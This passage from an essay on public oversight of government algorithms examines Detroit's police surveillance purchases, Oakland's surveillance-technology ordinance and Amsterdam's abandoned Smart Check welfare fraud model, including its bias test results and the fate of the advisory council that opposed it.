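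The campaign did change the rules for later purchases. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. But the police can skip the usual approval in "exigent circumstances". They define these circumstances themselves, and the council can approve them in a closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope".

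The campaigner also said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that when an institution repeatedly asks people to testify and never responds, it harms them by wearing down their sense that they can act politically. One campaigner's remark is weak evidence for such a general harm. A more obvious practical danger is that people who never get an answer eventually stop testifying, so the next review has to proceed without them.

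### Oakland's commission

Oakland, California, has the strongest arrangement of the three. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, the city cannot acquire surveillance technology until the commission has reviewed it and the city council has approved it. Before approving it, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Allegheny County reported that it had consulted people, but Oakland's ordinance makes consultation a legal condition of buying the technology. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed laws of this type by 2021.

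Pandey and Saxena credit four features of the Oakland system:

- a binding power to say no, which the ordinance established before any particular dispute;
- a reviewing body independent of the police;
- a burden of proof that falls on the agency;
- yearly reports on how the city uses the technology.

They note that residents won all four by organising outside the city government. They compare this with UTOPIA, a Scandinavian technology project in which workers had influence because their trade unions backed a legal agreement.

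The commission itself has less power than this list suggests, because it makes a recommendation that the elected council can reject. Of the five degrees, the commission has a secure right to be heard before the decision, and the findings the council must make give it something close to a right to an answer.

Even these rights depended on officials cooperating. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to get information from city departments. In 2021 a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by not handing over documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena do not report how the case ended. They also do not describe any purchase that the commission's review stopped or changed, so their evidence for Oakland's success is mostly the text of its law.

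### How far the claim holds

Pandey and Saxena chose these three cases because they differ in useful ways. Choosing cases this way is a legitimate way to develop a theory, but it cannot show how often inconvenient comments go missing from official records. All three cases are American, and in each, people outside the agency were already documenting their objections.

Relying on documents is also a weakness here because the crucial exchange in Detroit comes from a report by WDET, a local radio station, and not from the council's minutes. A journalist chose which remarks to quote, so a councillor may have answered Petty in a remark the report left out. The two researchers disagreed mostly about where to draw the line between how a document describes people's input and what it omits, and the argument depends on that line. They settled these disagreements by discussion and did not publish how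 often they had agreed.

The theory can also accommodate results that seem to contradict it. When Oakland's law gives residents real influence, Pandey and Saxena call this a "partial escape" that shows where the trap has moved. They say the trap has reproduced itself when the police allegedly disobey the law. They do name one finding that would prove them wrong, a case where a well-designed method gave a community real accountability over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. This is a fair test of whether people need legal power, but the claim about records could be false even if people do need it.

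Researchers could test the claim about records directly by comparing what people said with what officials wrote. They could record 20 consultation meetings, with permission, and sort the comments without knowing which ones reached the official report. Suppose people make 200 comments, 40 of which ask the agency to stop or restrict the tool. If the report includes 100 of the other 160 comments (63 per cent) but only ten of the 40 (25 per cent), the claim looks right. If the two shares are about the same, the report leaves out comments without favouring either kind.

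### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a fuller example because the objectors, the officials who overruled them and the test results are all on record. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the city's welfare model, Smart Check, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened.

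When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, call applicants in for interviews and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's initial check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more actual errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

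Officials had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm used in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The city's data protection officer, its data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

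The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who spoke for people on welfare, opposed the plan. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings failed to persuade it. In March 2022 the committee wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also argued that the algorithm was disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

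In response to the committee's comments, the city cut the number of variables and removed some that might introduce bias, including age. But it carried on with the project, and the committee stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the committee would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system.

Amsterdam also promised extensive human review. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff would receive training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. These measures could protect an applicant from a wrong final decision, but they did not address the committee's objection to the city scoring every applicant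 in the first place.

### What the tests found

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. The table converts the results for the model's first version to numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group.

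| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model seems biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another. It wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, but a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong. When the share of applicants who have actually done something wrong differs between two groups, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen the other. The city chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged in each group because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly.

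That choice was defensible, but it was about values, and welfare recipients were as qualified to make it as data scientists. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city council member, told reporters that politicians had not settled questions such as "What is bias?" either.

The developers then retrained the model so that past errors by applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less and those by Western applicants counted for more. In tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities. The city piloted the model on live applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The table shows which groups the process was more likely to flag wrongly at each stage.

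| Stage | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Women | Dutch |
| First model, on past applications | Men | Non-Dutch |
| Retrained model, on past applications | Men | About equal |
| Retrained model, in the live pilot | Women | Dutch |

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although its main purpose was to reduce them, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The comparison with caseworkers is tentative because accounts differ on whether they screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the old process by the time of the pilot.

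More than half of the cases the developers used to train the model had needed an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many problems there were. The city could have corrected for this by raising the score at which it flagged someone, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

### What stopped the project

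In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias", and that some parties would rightly have criticised him.

The Participation Council's comments changed which variables the model used, but the project continued for another 20 months after the council called for it to stop. When Groot Wassink ended it, he gave the bias in the test results as his reason. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the model, because staff had treated good results as permission to go on.

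The committee's opposition may still have indirectly helped end the project. Bad results did not automatically end it, since the project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The politician may have expected more criticism, and given up sooner, because the people who represent welfare recipients had already opposed the project in writing. But the childcare scandal would have made him cautious anyway, and his reported explanation did not mention the committee.

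The results also settled only part of the disagreement. The Algorithm Register described the model as proportionate because it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations, and the pilot contradicted this. The committee thought it disproportionate to score everyone to find a small number of frauds. That objection would be just as arguable if the model had worked perfectly, because testing whether a tool works does not answer objections to its purpose.

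Amsterdam's public account of the episode gives some support to Pandey and Saxena. In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city presents Smart Check as an example of participation and credits the committee with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm. It mentions that the project ended, but not that the committee had asked for this. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) uses the same phrase. These are short summaries, and the city may describe the objection elsewhere. But although the city's participation rules promise that it will explain its choices "honestly and clearly", a civil servant looking for a model to copy would be misled by these summaries.

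The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check is also out of date. Its status is now "out of use" and it was last edited in September 2025, but it still contains the claim that the model is better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate.

According to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the elected city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two were connected. Still, the abolition shows how easily a city can close an advisory body it created. Until a new system was ready, Amsterdam planned to consult organisations representing welfare recipients, without an ordinance guaranteeing them a role.

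### Who should have the last word

Amsterdam is a good argument for giving the committee binding powers. The committee objected at least a year before the pilot, gave reasons and turned out to be right about the risk of discrimination, but the city could continue anyway. Welfare recipients also cannot rely on elections to protect them. Amsterdam had about 35,000 recipients at the end of 2024, out of more than 900,000 residents, so a party could ignore them and still win.

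The main reply is the democratic objection that voters cannot remove a panel that refuses a child protection tool, even if children come to harm that the tool would have prevented. Children in the Colorado trial did better when staff could see a score, which suggests that such harm is a real possibility. A panel could also be one-sided. In Detroit, a panel made up only of people the police had wrongly identified would not have included the crime victims Tate was thinking of.

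A veto also favours the agency's existing process. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the choice "a bit like no decision", because the old process has biases too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the committee had always said so. If the committee could have vetoed the project in March 2022, the city might have avoided much of the roughly €535,000 it spent. But it might also never have measured its caseworkers' bias, which it did while developing the model.

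Elected politicians often do not make these decisions, although the democratic objection assumes that they otherwise would. Detroit's police signed their first contract without a council vote. Amsterdam's councillors learned about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, and IJmker felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. In such cases, a rule like Oakland's moves power from officials to the elected council. Green's proposal that a democratically accountable body approve each tool would do much the same.

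But a vote by elected politicians does not by itself ensure that anyone considers the objection, as Detroit's 2020 vote shows. A reasonable compromise is to give the panel binding powers over the process and leave the final choice to elected politicians. The panel could insist on seeing documents, require a test before anyone's benefits depend on the tool, and delay the decision until it receives a written answer to its objection. If the panel still objects, the council could overrule it only by voting in public and giving reasons.

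This compromise would not satisfy people who think the state should never score welfare applicants, however the vote goes. They may have to persuade voters or go to court, like anyone else who believes a policy violates their rights. The compromise also doesn't suit every tool. A public vote of the whole council on transcription software for team meetings would waste time, so the panel should first have to show that the tool could affect somebody's rights, safety or services.

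### When advice has changed a decision

There are few well-documented cases in which reviewers' advice changed what a public body did with AI. The table compares the four cases in this section.

| Case | Authority of those who objected | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | None recorded for families | Nothing traced to families | Poverty as a sign of risk |
| Detroit | Right to be heard | Rules for later purchases | The contract |
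| Oakland | Review before the elected council decides | The procedure for buying technology | Access to documents, according to the lawsuit |
| Amsterdam | Right to be heard | The variables in the model | The decision to run a pilot |

The four cases show what reviewers lacked when officials ignored them and what the few successes had in common, but they cannot prove which conditions make advice effective.

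Early timing is the clearest condition for a review to change a decision. Amsterdam's committee could change the variables because the developers were still choosing them. But it first saw the plan about two years after design work began, when the city had already invested in the idea. Detroit's campaigners were arguing against a three-year-old contract. A council should therefore ask a panel whether the council needs a tool before asking which features the tool should have.

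Agencies also need a duty to answer reviewers' requests to stop, as well as their suggestions for improvement. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publicly record demands not to deploy a system, along with other dissent. A council could add a row to its consultation report headed "Requests not to proceed, and our answer". With such a row, Amsterdam would have had to explain publicly in 2022 why it thought scoring every applicant was proportionate. It might have had a good answer, but welfare recipients and councillors could have judged that answer themselves.

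Somebody then has to chase the answer, which volunteers can't do well in their spare time. Oakland's nine commissioners had stronger legal rights than many panels have, but no full-time staff to enforce them. A council that pays an official to follow up a panel's work should make sure she does not report to the director who bought the tool. Otherwise she may have to choose between pressing her boss for documents and staying on good terms with him.

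Access to documents matters because an agency's own tests cover only the problems it thought to check for. Early in 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for Smart Check's code, documents and data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed their own tests. The city ran them on its computers and sent back only the totals. The tests showed that the model was more likely to flag parents wrongly, which the city had not checked. Panels could use the same method, with help from an analyst. The method requires some trust, since the city could have sent false figures and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But it means a public body can't cite privacy as a reason to refuse all outside scrutiny.

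Finally, not going ahead has to be a real option. Amsterdam could stop Smart Check fairly easily because its own staff had built the model, the pilot was short and no supplier was expecting five years of payments. Even so, the team wanted to continue after poor results. It would help to agree beforehand what result will end a pilot. For example, a city could commit to stopping if the model leads to more investigations than caseworkers did, or if it wrongly flags one group at least a fifth more often than another. Smart Check would have failed under either rule, and nobody would have had to weigh the embarrassment of stopping against the years of work already done.

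Refusing a tool without doing anything else leaves the old problems in place, so the city also needs a better alternative. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted it to deal with rising living costs and the amount of paperwork recipients have to complete. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.
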